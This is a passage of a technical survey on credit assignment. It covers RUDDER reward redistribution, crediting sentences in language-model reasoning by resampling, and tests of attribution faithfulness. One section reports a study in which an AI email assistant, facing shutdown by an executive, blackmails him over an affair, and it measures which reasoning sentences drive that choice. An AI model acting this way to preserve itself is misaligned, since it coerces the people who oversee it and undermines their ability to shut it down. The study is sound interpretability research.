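A slow, steady rise is the difficult case. If the score climbs by the same amount at every step, the running average follows at a constant distance. Because d measures this same distance, the score eventually lies only about 1·d from the average and never reaches 2.5·d. Unless the inputs behave unusually, only the age limit triggers a new explanation, which covers just the last ten seconds of a rise that may have lasted an hour. Explaining the change since the previous refresh would help, and the wrapper allows this as long as the two windows overlap. Storing the prediction difference at every step would add almost no overhead and leave no gaps, but it would not identify which sensor was responsible.

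It is also unclear whether SWING is worth scheduling. Rajkumar and colleagues masked the top-ranked readings in 50 temperature cases and measured how much the change in score shrank. The average was −0.015 for SWING, meaning that the change grew slightly. It was 0.024 for ordinary integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros and 0.026 for a sampling approximation to Shapley values, and the 95% intervals for SWING's shortfall against both excluded zero. The test used one simulated dataset and one trained model, and it masked readings by setting them to zero on a normalised scale, whereas Kim and colleagues carried the last values forward. Still, ordinary integrated gradients took about 13 milliseconds per explanation on the same kind of processor. A monitoring system could therefore run them at every step with little more computation than the adaptive schedule requires, keeping every displayed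 explanation current.

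## Dividing a delayed reward among earlier steps

People read the credits in patient monitoring, but a reinforcement learning program learns from them, so noisy credits slow its learning and biased ones can teach it the wrong behaviour.

The program, called the agent, observes a state, chooses an action and arrives in a new state, and repeats this until the episode ends. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and the action value q(s, a) is the average return of episodes in which the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent that knows the action values can improve by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

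When the only reward comes at the end, the values of early actions are hard to estimate. Monte Carlo methods average the returns of all episodes that contain the action, so every chance event after the action adds noise. Temporal-difference methods move each estimate part of the way towards the estimate for the next step, so the reward takes many episodes to affect the estimates for early steps. If all estimates start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate ten steps from the end first changes in the tenth episode, by one ten-billionth of the reward.

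Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the example of a person who repairs and sells pocket watches and must decide whether a certain brand is worth repairing. The sale price is known, but the delivery costs come later and vary with factors such as the weather. If the repairer could charge the brand's average delivery cost at the moment of repair, they could decide by averaging the immediate costs. RUDDER similarly gives each step the part of the final reward that became predictable at that step.

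### Moving a reward without changing the task

Two decision problems are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if every episode has the same expected return in both. Moving a reward of 100 from the last step to the third, or splitting it between them, leaves the episode's return at 100. The ranking of policies by expected return therefore stays the same, as do the best policies. This is RUDDER's first theorem, and it holds even if the reward is divided poorly. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) proves the same for problems in which the agent observes only part of the state.

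The theorem doesn't say which division is best. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after every step, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. Each action has then received everything it can expect to earn, and nothing is delayed any more. Their second theorem states that, for a given policy, this happens exactly when the expected reward for step t is

q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

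where q refers to the original problem with its delayed reward.

In outline, the proof first assumes that the agent can expect no reward after step t. The rewards up to step t must then add up to the expected return, q(sₜ, aₜ). The rewards up to step t − 1 must likewise add up to q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), so the reward for step t is the difference between the two action values. The converse follows from a property shown earlier. An ideal prefix predictor of the return outputs these same action values, and the later differences between its successive predictions average to zero, so the differences are an optimal redistribution. *RREDCoT* (2026) starts from this condition to reward segments of a language model's reasoning.

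A third theorem shows that, with an optimal redistribution, the average immediate reward for an action is its original action value minus an amount that depends only on the state. Suppose the agent reaches a state with a forecast of 0.4, where one action has a value of 0.6 and another 0.3. Subtracting the forecast gives average rewards of 0.2 and −0.1. The gap is still 0.3, so the agent can find the better action by averaging immediate rewards.

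This simple method makes the reward depend on the previous state and action as well as the current ones, so the equation that temporal-difference learning relies on generally no longer holds exactly. The action values are also specific to one policy, so the predictor has to keep learning as the agent improves.

### What hindsight does to the rewards

RUDDER could use any attribution method, including IG and LRP, to divide the predicted return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer prediction differences to avoid the noise that later steps would add to the rewards.

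In the three-coin game, y = 2x₁x₃ + x₂. Suppose a player chooses the first coin's face and the other two coins are still random. The table shows the rewards the player could receive for choosing 1, and how many such episodes are needed to estimate the average reward with a standard error of 0.05.

| Reward for choosing 1 | Possible values | Mean | Standard deviation | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
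| Whole outcome | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1.12 | 500 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Shapley, averaged | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Prediction differences | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

(The last row assumes a perfect predictor, and training one would take many episodes of its own.)

All the noise in the IG and Shapley rewards comes from the third coin, which the player hasn't seen when choosing. Here both rewards are still less noisy than the whole outcome, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that IG can also increase the noise. In a game worth x₁(1 + x₂) − x₂, a player who chooses x₁ = 1 always ends up with 1, yet IG credits that choice with 1 if x₂ is 0 and 1.5 if x₂ is 1. If LRP divides the actual return, the variance stays the same. If it divides the predicted return, the original noise moves into a correction at the end, but the dependence on later steps adds new noise.

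When each step's reward is the difference between successive predictions of the return, all the chance variation in the return goes into the final correction. But prediction errors also produce false rewards, and the agent can't tell the two apart early in training.

Retrospective credits cause another problem besides noise, because they let a later action change an earlier step's reward. Most learning algorithms assume this can't happen, so they judge an action only by the rewards from that step onwards. Return equivalence doesn't solve this problem, because it guarantees only that the best policy has the highest total over the whole episode.

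Suppose the first coin shows 1 and the player chooses what the third shows. Choosing 1 instead of 0 raises the outcome by 2. With prediction differences, the two choices receive rewards of 1 and −1, a gap of 2. The gap is 1.5 with averaged Shapley values and only 1 with IG, because the rest of the gain is assigned to the first step, where it can't influence the third. If choosing 1 also carried a penalty of 1.2, it would still be the right choice, with a net gain of 0.8. But with IG its total reward would be 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the alternative's would be 0, so an agent that ignores rewards from earlier steps would learn to choose 0. Arjona-Medina and colleagues raise a related objection to look-ahead advice, an older method whose extra reward depends on the agent's next action. They conclude that an agent can't use the method directly to select its current action.

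### Late states that already hold the answer

In a standard reinforcement-learning problem, the state contains everything relevant to the future. If an agent gets a treasure at the end for having picked up a key, the last state has to record that the agent has the key. A network that predicts the return from the whole sequence can then use the last state alone, in which case the pickup gets no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem.

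To fix this, they feed the network the differences between consecutive states. An indicator for the key changes from 0 to 1 when the agent picks it up, so its difference is 1 at that step and 0 at every other step. The event appears in the input only once, so the network has to store it in memory to predict the return.

The theory behind this assumes that the differences are independent of each other, but in real tasks they often aren't. If a door opens only with the key, seeing it open already implies that the key was picked up, so a network could again ignore the pickup. For Atari games, the input was the pixel-by-pixel difference between two frames together with the current frame, which may bring back some of the problem. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute a failure in the game Double Dunk to explaining away. The final score there was −5.1 with RUDDER and −0.3 without it.

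The predicted return rarely equals the actual one, so RUDDER adds a last reward,

correction = actual return − sum of all credits.

If the credits sum to 0.8 and the episode succeeds with a return of 1, the correction is 0.2. Adding it makes the total equal the return, as the first theorem requires. For a perfect predictor, the correction averages zero and reflects only chance. In some experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues spread the correction evenly over all steps instead. Each step's reward then includes a small share of the final prediction error, so it no longer depends only on past inputs.

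### The experiments of 2018

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three small artificial tasks, each designed to show the weakness of a different kind of competing method. In all three, RUDDER used prediction differences from an LSTM, and they mainly measured how many episodes an agent needed to solve the task.

- **Grid World.** A bomb will explode at the end of the episode. The agent can defuse it, which succeeds half the time and earns a large delayed reward, or run away. Small immediate rewards favour running away. RUDDER learned faster than temporal-difference learning, Monte Carlo estimates and Monte Carlo tree search at every delay (p < 10⁻¹²).
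- **The Choice.** Only the first action matters, but large random amounts accumulate afterwards and hide its effect. RUDDER was again fastest (p < 10⁻⁸).
- **Trace-Back.** Moving up and then right costs 50 at once and earns 150 at the end, while any other start earns 50 at once. The later moves are irrelevant. The main competitors were reward-shaping methods, which add helpful extra rewards but leave the delayed one in place. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give p < 10⁻¹⁷, although some p-values in their detailed results are as large as 10⁻⁶.

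The average number of episodes for The Choice shows how the delay affects each method.

| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning (temporal difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly depends on the delay, as the theory predicts, but these figures don't support describing it as "exponentially faster". Q-learning needed 2.6 times as many episodes when the delay rose from 10 to 20, and 2.2 times as many when it rose from 20 to 35. If the growth were exponential, the second factor would have been more than 4.

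In Trace-Back with a delay of 20, RUDDER needed about 1,050 episodes to solve the task, while the best shaping method needed 35,852. The comparison leaves out Monte Carlo estimates, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge solve this task very quickly. The result therefore shows that RUDDER learns faster than methods that pass information back step by step, but not that it learns faster than every simple alternative.

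The experiments on 52 Atari games added RUDDER to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and compared the combination with PPO alone over 200 million game frames and three random seeds. Because the credits use only past inputs, the program could redistribute rewards while a game was still running. To limit the harm from a bad predictor, it mixed the signals from the original and the redistributed rewards. With returns scaled to lie between −10 and 10, a final prediction error of 1 gave the redistributed rewards half the weight, and an error of 2 or more gave them none.

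RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and had the higher final score on 29. If the two programs were equally likely to win each game, RUDDER would win at least 32 games about 6% of the time and at least 29 about a quarter of the time, so the counts alone are weak evidence of a general improvement. The evidence is stronger for games with long delays, four of which Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected.

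| Game | Final score, PPO | Final score, PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |

In Bowling, the points arrive only after a turn of more than 200 frames, and RUDDER moved them to the actions that steer the ball. In Seaquest, it rewarded the submarine for surfacing to refill its oxygen. It did harm in other games, where the network learned slowly (Breakout), overfitted to the first levels (Qbert), or ended with a 77% lower score (Gopher). Redistribution also can't help an agent that never finds the reward, and both programs scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

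None of these experiments compares prediction differences with IG or LRP. A fourth artificial task used LRP but not differences. Arras and colleagues compared only gate rules within LRP and did not train an agent on the results. The preference for differences is therefore based only on the theoretical argument.

### Learning from a few demonstrations

RUDDER's LSTM needs many episodes, including some with high returns, and in hard tasks an agent may take too long to find any. Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2020), in *Align-RUDDER*, replace the LSTM with a method that biologists use to compare proteins. They start from a handful of successful demonstrations and proceed as follows:

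1. Group the changes between consecutive states into about 20 kinds of event, so that each demonstration becomes a string of events.
2. Line up the strings so that shared events fall into the same columns. A match on an event scores 1 divided by its frequency, so an event that makes up 5% of the demonstrations scores 20 and one that makes up half of them scores 2.
3. Summarise the columns in a profile that can score any new sequence by its similarity to the demonstrations.
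4. Reward each new step with the change in the score of the sequence so far, scaled to the size of the return, and correct the total at the end.

Patil and colleagues state explicitly that the rewards before the correction depend only on past inputs. These rewards come from a score of how closely the agent follows a known strategy, not from changes in a forecast, so an equally good new strategy would get little credit until the end. If the demonstrations share no strategy, the alignment fails and the whole reward stays at the end.

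In a one-dimensional game with a key and a chest, Patil and colleagues trained both models on 2, 5 or 10 episodes and checked whether the important actions received more than the average reward. Alignment identified 96% of these actions and the LSTM 46%. On two grid-world tasks with up to ten demonstrations, alignment learned significantly faster than the LSTM and three methods for learning from demonstrations.

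Align-RUDDER then used ten human demonstrations of the video game Minecraft, where a player must gather materials and build a series of tools before mining a diamond. Only the diamond earned a reward. The method divided the task into 31 subtasks and obtained a diamond in 0.1% of attempts. If each subtask had succeeded half the time, the rate would have been about 5 in 10 billion.

### Return decomposition since 2025

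Many later methods drop the forecasts and directly fit a reward for each state and action, so that the rewards add up to the episode's return. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) takes this approach. Once the model is trained, a step's reward depends only on the current state and action, so it uses no future inputs.

However, a good fit doesn't guarantee that the reward arrives early. If the state in the coin game records earlier tosses, rewards of 0, x₂ and 2x₁x₃ add up to the outcome exactly, but the first step gets nothing, and its reward is still as delayed as before. The prediction differences fit equally well, apart from the constant starting forecast. If the fitted rewards only approximately match the return, replacing the original reward with them may change the best policies, unless a correction makes up the difference.

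Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, looks for the few decisions that matter and gives the other steps no credit. The method counts how often each part of the state changes after each action. If the rates differ significantly between actions, it treats that part as under the agent's control. It then averages the returns that followed each choice at the relevant decision points. As in Monte Carlo learning, these averages include the effects of chance events after the decision, but the program needs very few averages.

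Selvakumar compared this method with RUDDER on a version of the watch-repair problem in which one decision determines the return 50 steps later. Over 20 random seeds, the new method needed 1,532 episodes on average and RUDDER needed 3,327 (p < 0.001). One of the new method's seeds took 7,757 episodes, and the other 19 averaged about 1,205. The task suits the method well because it has two actions and a small, fully visible state. Selvakumar considers the same statistical test intractable when the agent sees only part of the state or works in natural language.

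Other methods deliberately use the outcome. Selvakumar describes one, Hindsight Credit Assignment, which learns how likely each action was, given what eventually happened. In the coin game, the first coin lands on 1 in half of all episodes, in every episode that ends with y = 3, and in a third of those that end with y = 1. A toss of 1 therefore makes y = 3 more likely and y = 1 less likely. Hindsight is useful because a single outcome provides evidence about every action that could have led to it, including actions the agent didn't take in that episode.

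*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) makes a broader case for using the whole sequence. Discounting, the common practice of multiplying a reward by a factor below 1 for each step of delay, favours recent actions whether or not they were relevant. Yet a podcast recommendation might affect whether a listener is still active months later, after thousands of other interactions. A company can't replay those months to average out the noise, but it has a complete record of the interactions.

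A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, takes this record as input and outputs the earlier events that best explain each outcome, with a weight for each event. A program then divides the reward in proportion to the weights. If a reward of 10 has two explanations with weights 0.6 and 0.2, they get 7.5 and 2.5. The program can repeat the division for the causes of those events, and the total stays at 10. The language model has already learned much about how the world works, so it doesn't have to learn every connection by trial and error. The explanations also don't depend on the size of the reward, so a developer can change the reward function and reuse them.

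Corcoll and colleagues tested this on Crafter, a survival game with a long chain of tools, after moving all the rewards for technology to the end of each episode. PPO alone stayed close to random play. In episodes of at most 150 steps, the new method did about as well as LaRe, which also uses a language model to build its rewards. In episodes of up to 1,000 steps, it scored about twice as high as LaRe.

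The method preserves the total return only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.7% of its value, so moving it to the first step makes it about 150 times as important. This can change which policy is best, and some of the gain over PPO may come from undoing the discount. The bias from the coin example also applies, because any reward credited to an earlier event is not credited to the later actions that made the reward possible. This bias may matter little in Crafter if the credit still favors the right actions, but it would matter more where useful actions carry a penalty.

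Corcoll and colleagues don't include RUDDER in the Crafter comparison. LaRe fits a reward for each step, so its rewards are past-only, but it also uses its language model differently, to help design the reward function rather than to interpret each episode. The gap between their method and LaRe therefore doesn't show how much hindsight itself contributes. A direct test would ask the same language model for a forecast after each step, without showing it the rest of the episode, and train an agent on the differences between successive forecasts.

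## Crediting the steps of a language model's reasoning

A language model that reasons before it answers writes the sequence itself, so we don't need a second model to forecast the outcome. We can stop the text after any sentence, let the model finish it many times, and count how often it reaches a given answer.

### The chance of reaching an answer

The value V of a prefix is the probability that the model, continuing from it with its usual random sampling, ends with that answer. The credit of sentence t is

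V(question and sentences 1 to t) − V(question and sentences 1 to t − 1).

This is again the prediction difference, known in reinforcement learning as the advantage. V is by definition the expected outcome given the prefix, so it is the ideal prefix predictor of the model's own answer, and the only errors come from estimating V.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem in which the model writes twice, in nearly the same words, that there may be a mistake. The first sentence, which proposes checking the problem setup, left the chance of the final answer unchanged. The second, which questions the coordinates of one point, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

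The credits also depend on which answer is the target. If it is the correct answer, the credits are past-only. Du and colleagues mostly use the answer the model eventually gave, which nobody knows until the text is complete. We could record the chance of every answer at each step, and those numbers would stay fixed, but we would still need the ending to choose which ones to report. Using the eventual answer also means that the credits no longer average zero. If a model had a 30% chance of giving some answer at the start and ended up giving it, the credits must add up to 0.7, whether the answer is right or wrong.

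### What sampling can detect

With N continuations, the estimate of V has a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/N), which is 0.05 for V = ½ and N = 100. A credit is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.07. The table gives the smallest change that a standard test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, calculated with the formula of Du and colleagues.

| Continuations per prefix | Standard error of a credit | Detectable change |
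|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 392 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

These figures are for values near ½, and the errors shrink as V approaches 0 or 1.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) sampled 100 continuations per sentence for 20 solutions to mathematics problems, which averaged 144 sentences each. If no sentence in a solution of that length mattered and the value stayed at ½, about seven sentences would still appear to change it by more than 0.14 because of sampling error. The sampling also takes a lot of computation. The solutions averaged 4,208 tokens, so if a typical continuation is half that long, one solution requires generating about 30 million tokens.

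In an earlier study, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of single tokens in answers by GPT-3.5. They drew 30 continuations for every next token with a probability of at least 5%. In one answer, the correct actress remained the most likely final answer until the model named a different one in its first reasoning step, after which the wrong answer was almost certain. The share of answers with at least one such sudden change ranged from 0% on a coin-flip task to 63% on a task about the last letters of names.

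Real jumps are hard to tell from noise with 30 continuations. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) drew up to 1,000 and found that the curves became smooth except at a few sharp forks. The noise fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of continuations, as expected if it comes from sampling rather than from the model's sensitivity to every word.

This suggests a method that needs fewer continuations. If a sentence changes nothing, the prefixes before and after it have the same value, so their continuations can be pooled. *Forking Fast* first detects sudden changes and then averages between them. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, this was as accurate as 3.3 times as much raw data. It gave no advantage with 100 continuations, and it was slightly worse than the raw data around the largest forks. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions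 and two models with 8 billion parameters.

Du and colleagues similarly pool continuations across steps, so 50 continuations per step provide 1,250 for a stretch of 25 steps. They call a step consequential if the value probably changed by more than 0.1 and they can trace the change to that step alone. When they split the continuations in half, 97% to 99% of the steps selected using one half were selected again using the other. When they tested each step separately, only 10% to 36% were. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 1.8% of steps were consequential.

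Pooling has two drawbacks. First, the estimate for a step uses continuations from later prefixes, so it can change as the text grows, even though the true credit does not change. A live monitor would have to draw more continuations at each step instead of pooling. Second, the method assumes that the value changes suddenly. In simulations where the value rose steadily over five steps, it still singled out one step as consequential 81% of the time.

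Some influences are gradual. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They picked 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the question and let the model continue from longer and longer parts of this reasoning. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose little by little, with no single decisive sentence. The credit for each sentence could be too small to detect even though the total is large.

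To study kinds of sentences, researchers can pool across texts instead. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview a job applicant, generated 500 pieces of reasoning per résumé version, and drew only one continuation from each sentence. They grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged the changes in the chance of a yes. A single change has a standard error of up to 0.71, but the average of 500 independent changes has a standard error of about 0.03. Sentences that called the applicant overqualified made a no much more likely. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a no 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

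### Training a model to predict the value

Training a language model by reinforcement requires credits for a great many texts. PPO, the algorithm used in the Atari experiments, trains a value network alongside the model to predict V from the prefix. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (*VinePPO*, 2024) checked such a network against averages of 256 continuations on mathematics problems. The network explained 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes. But when they sampled five possible next steps, it did little better than chance at picking the one with the highest value for most of the training.

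These results are compatible because a network can explain most of the variance by telling easy problems from hard ones, or promising solutions from failed ones, but credit depends on small differences between neighbouring prefixes, which the network's errors can easily obscure.

VinePPO replaces the value network with nine continuations per reasoning step. Each credit then has a standard error of up to 0.24, so it is far too noisy to explain a single solution. But the estimates are unbiased, so much of the noise cancels over many training examples. VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time on a model with 1.1 billion parameters and in two thirds of the time on one with 7 billion, although each training step took longer.

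(Restarting from a prefix isn't always exact. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns that feeding the text back in can differ from resuming the model's original internal state. The cut can also fall in the middle of an idea. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model marks the boundaries of its own thoughts as it writes, and restarts happen only there.)

Developers also train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Different models' scores measure different things. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a score is the probability that a step is correct, and the training labels mark the first error. Other models predict the value V, and some predict the change in V. A step that correctly restates the question gets the highest score for correctness but usually doesn't change V. A mistake that the model always corrects later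 is still an incorrect step, but it doesn't lower V.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for rewarding changes in V. Suppose a search program must choose between a step that lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 and one that raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by value favours the harmful step because it started from a better position. When Setlur and colleagues trained models on values computed with a strong second model, the trained models learned only to rephrase the question, which keeps the value high without making progress.

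Their method measures progress with a "prover", a model that completes the solution in place of the one being trained. The credit a step receives depends on the prover. Suppose the prover gets four attempts and succeeds if any of them is correct. A step that raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the prover's chance from 0.34 to 0.59, so it receives a credit of 0.25 instead of the 0.1 it would receive with a single attempt. A step that raises the chance per attempt from 0.8 to 0.9 receives less than 0.002, because the prover would almost certainly have succeeded anyway. If the prover is too strong or too weak, almost every step receives zero credit.

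Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict these credits and added them to the reward for a correct final answer. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, this raised test accuracy by more than 7% and needed about a sixth as many training samples. A prover can be the right choice for training, but its credits describe how a step affects the prover and don't explain why the original model reached its answer.

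### Step credits from labels for whole answers

Sampling continuations to label training data is expensive. With ten steps per solution and eight continuations per step, each problem requires 80 extra completions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid this by defining the reward for a whole answer y as

r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model and β is a constant. They train π so that correct answers get high rewards. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into one term per token. The credit of token t is

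β · log(π(yₜ | earlier tokens) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier tokens)).

With their β of 0.05, a token that is twice as likely under π as under π_ref gets a credit of 0.035. Each credit is available as soon as its token arrives, and the credits add up to r(y).

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total q is a kind of value:

q = β · log E[exp(r(y)/β) | prefix],

with the average taken over continuations by the reference model. They call this an exact expectation of the reward, but it is an exponential average, which gives extra weight to the best continuations. If rewards of −0.1 and 0.1 are equally likely, the ordinary average is 0 and q is 0.066. A credit is therefore a change in an optimistic forecast, and on text from the reference model the credits average less than zero unless the two models agree.

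In their tests, the scores were better at picking the best of 64 answers than scores from a model trained on sampled step labels, even though that model's data and training took about 38 times as much computation. This is only an indirect test of how well the scores credit individual steps, because a score can rank whole solutions well and still divide the credit badly among their steps.

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the difference formula to reward models trained on human preferences. Such a model normally scores a complete response. *RED* uses it to score the response after every token and, following RUDDER, credits each token with the change in score. The credits add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. In the paper's example, a response confirming that Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse scores 0.8, and the word "Yes" gets the largest share.

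No further training is necessary, but the reward model was trained only on complete responses. Its score after "Yes" may not predict the final score well, just as a classifier trained only on its last prediction makes poor early predictions. Responses were still better than with ordinary PPO on question answering for all three base models tested. This improvement is weak evidence that the credits are accurate, since even a poor division of the reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

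There may also be a limit to how well models can predict credit from the text. Du and colleagues trained language models to find the consequential steps. The models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers but at most 0.10 on correct ones, where random guessing scores about 0.02. Because the labels contain sampling noise, even a perfect predictor would score only about 0.5 or 0.6. The models may have scored higher on wrong answers partly because the consequential step there is often the one that states the answer, which is an easy pattern to find.

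### Forcing an immediate answer

The estimate that takes the least compute comes from interrupting the model and making it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues did this by adding the words "Therefore, the final answer is" after each sentence and sampling 100 answers. Each answer takes a few tokens instead of thousands.

But this measures the chance of the answer if the reasoning stops here, whereas V is the chance if it continues. Suppose a model can solve a problem only by writing out a long calculation, which it always does correctly once it has chosen the right method.

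| After | Chance if it continues | Chance if it must answer now |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Choosing the method | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The calculation | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With continuations, choosing the method gets a credit of 0.4 and the calculation gets 0, whereas with forced answers they get 0 and 0.8.

Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in real solutions. Calculations had the largest effects under forced answers, while sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had larger effects when the model could continue. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four digits for each 6, which gives 20, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, was falling. In sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal, and that chance rose sharply. Forced answers did not show the rise, presumably because 20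 was still the only answer the model had worked out.

The added words are also a problem because they make the model give an answer at a point where it would never have done so itself, and where it might have been about to reject its provisional answer. Forced answers are still useful for finding when a model could have stopped reasoning.

### What would have happened without the step

A difference credit compares a sentence with everything the model might have written in its place, including the same idea in other words. Suppose the model would express this idea next with probability k, and V is the same for every wording. If V_with is the value after the idea and V_other is the average value after anything else, the value before the sentence is k · V_with + (1 − k) · V_other. Subtracting this from V_with gives

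credit = (1 − k) · (V_with − V_other).

The second factor is the effect of replacing the sentence with a different one. A predictable sentence therefore gets little credit, even if replacing it would have a large effect. Bogdan and colleagues estimate the replacement effect by keeping only continuations whose next sentence differs in meaning from the original. Du and colleagues point out that this estimate becomes very noisy when the model nearly always makes the same point, because few of the 100 continuations remain.

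The model can return to an idea after it has been replaced. Suppose k is 0.5, and the chance of success is 0.9 if the idea appears at any point and 0.1 if it never does. Suppose also that when the model starts with something else, it still comes back to the idea 80% of the time. Then V_other is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

| Comparison | Effect of the sentence |
|---|---|
| With whatever the model might write next | 0.08 |
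| With a different next sentence | 0.16 |
| With texts where the idea never appears | 0.80 |

Macar and colleagues measure the last of these by resampling repeatedly until the idea no longer reappears. They applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant discovers that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair. All the texts they analysed led to blackmail. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling and had almost no effect on the decision. Plans to use the affair as leverage had a larger effect. But the comparison is retrospective, and texts in which an idea never returns may differ in other ways that also affect the outcome.

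Sentences inserted by hand can affect a model's behavior less than similar sentences it generates itself. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the assistant's reasoning. Those written by people or copied from other texts changed the blackmail rate little on average, and the model often ignored or overwrote text that didn't fit. Sentences with similar meanings that the model generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

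*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) intervenes on earlier parts of a finished text and measures the effect on later parts as they were originally written. The model doesn't write a new continuation, so it can't reintroduce a deleted idea.

Du and colleagues found that 61% of solutions had a high chance of success from the first step when a model's thinking mode was on, compared with 24% when it was off. They conclude that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But V, the chance of success from a given step, takes into account all the reasoning still to come. A model that always works through a long logical expression correctly has a value of 1 from the start, so every step gets zero credit, even though the model might fail if it had to answer without those steps. Du and colleagues use a similar example to distinguish credit from logical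 necessity. The high starting values show that success was predictable, but testing whether the model needed the reasoning would require stopping it early or preventing the steps.

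## Testing whether the credits are faithful

The clinicians who rated explanations of hospital alerts judged whether the explanations were plausible. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model actually uses, whether or not that looks plausible to a person. Nobody can directly observe what a real network uses, so each test needs a substitute for the right answer, and tests with different substitutes can rank the same methods in opposite orders.

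### Checks that follow from the definition

Testing whether credits depend only on past inputs doesn't require knowing the correct credits. The test replaces everything after step t with the end of another sequence and checks whether the credits of steps 1 to t stay the same, up to rounding, with random seeds fixed. Cutting the sequence off at t is simpler, but it also changes the length, which can itself affect some methods. Both versions should start from the raw data. If a program has already scaled a patient's readings by their average over the whole stay, the early steps already contain information from later ones.

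One mismatch shows that a method isn't past-only, but matches are only weak evidence that it is. In the three-coin example, integrated gradients (IG) with a zero baseline fails on (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). But it gives the first coin 0 in both (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0), so testing only those two sequences would wrongly pass it. A method that gives every step zero credit would also pass.

The sum check compares the total credit with the prediction minus the reference value. For IG, a mismatch shows that the program used too few points on the path. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that any method that satisfies completeness passes trivially. Prediction differences pass even when the forecasts are nonsense. A method that gives random credits to every step except the last, and the remainder to the last, would also pass. If it knows the sequence length in advance, this method is also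 past-only.

Prediction differences therefore need a third check, for whether the forecasts are calibrated. For example, among all prefixes where the forecast is close to 0.3, about 30% should end in the event. It is best to check this separately at each step, since forecasts that are too high at hour 2 and too low at hour 20 can look calibrated when pooled. If forecasts are poorly calibrated at a step, later credits will include corrections of those errors. Good calibration isn't sufficient, though, because the faulty coin predictor that outputs 1 until the last toss is right on average at every step and would pass.

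An ideal predictor's next credit averages zero given everything so far, so a stricter check is to train a second model to predict the credit of step t from the steps before it. If this model beats a constant guess of zero on new data, some of the credit at step t belongs to earlier steps. For the constant coin predictor, the third credit averages 1 after two 1s and −1 after two 0s, so even a simple regression would detect the error. If the final prediction is correct and no prefix predicts any later credit, every forecast must be ideal, because each one equals the average of the next forecast given the inputs so far. In practice, the check is limited by the second model, which may miss a complicated pattern.

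These checks compare forecasts with the outcome. Even if a risk score is badly calibrated, its differences still accurately record how the score changed. If the predictor stands in for another model, the checks use that model's output as the outcome.

### Planted answers

Researchers can also generate artificial data in which they know what determines the label. Tonekaboni and colleagues built three such datasets to test FIT, which scores measurements at the newest time step by how much of the change in the prediction they explain.

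- **Spike.** Each sequence has three features over 80 steps, with occasional spikes. The label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one particular feature and stays there. The planted answer is that one observation.
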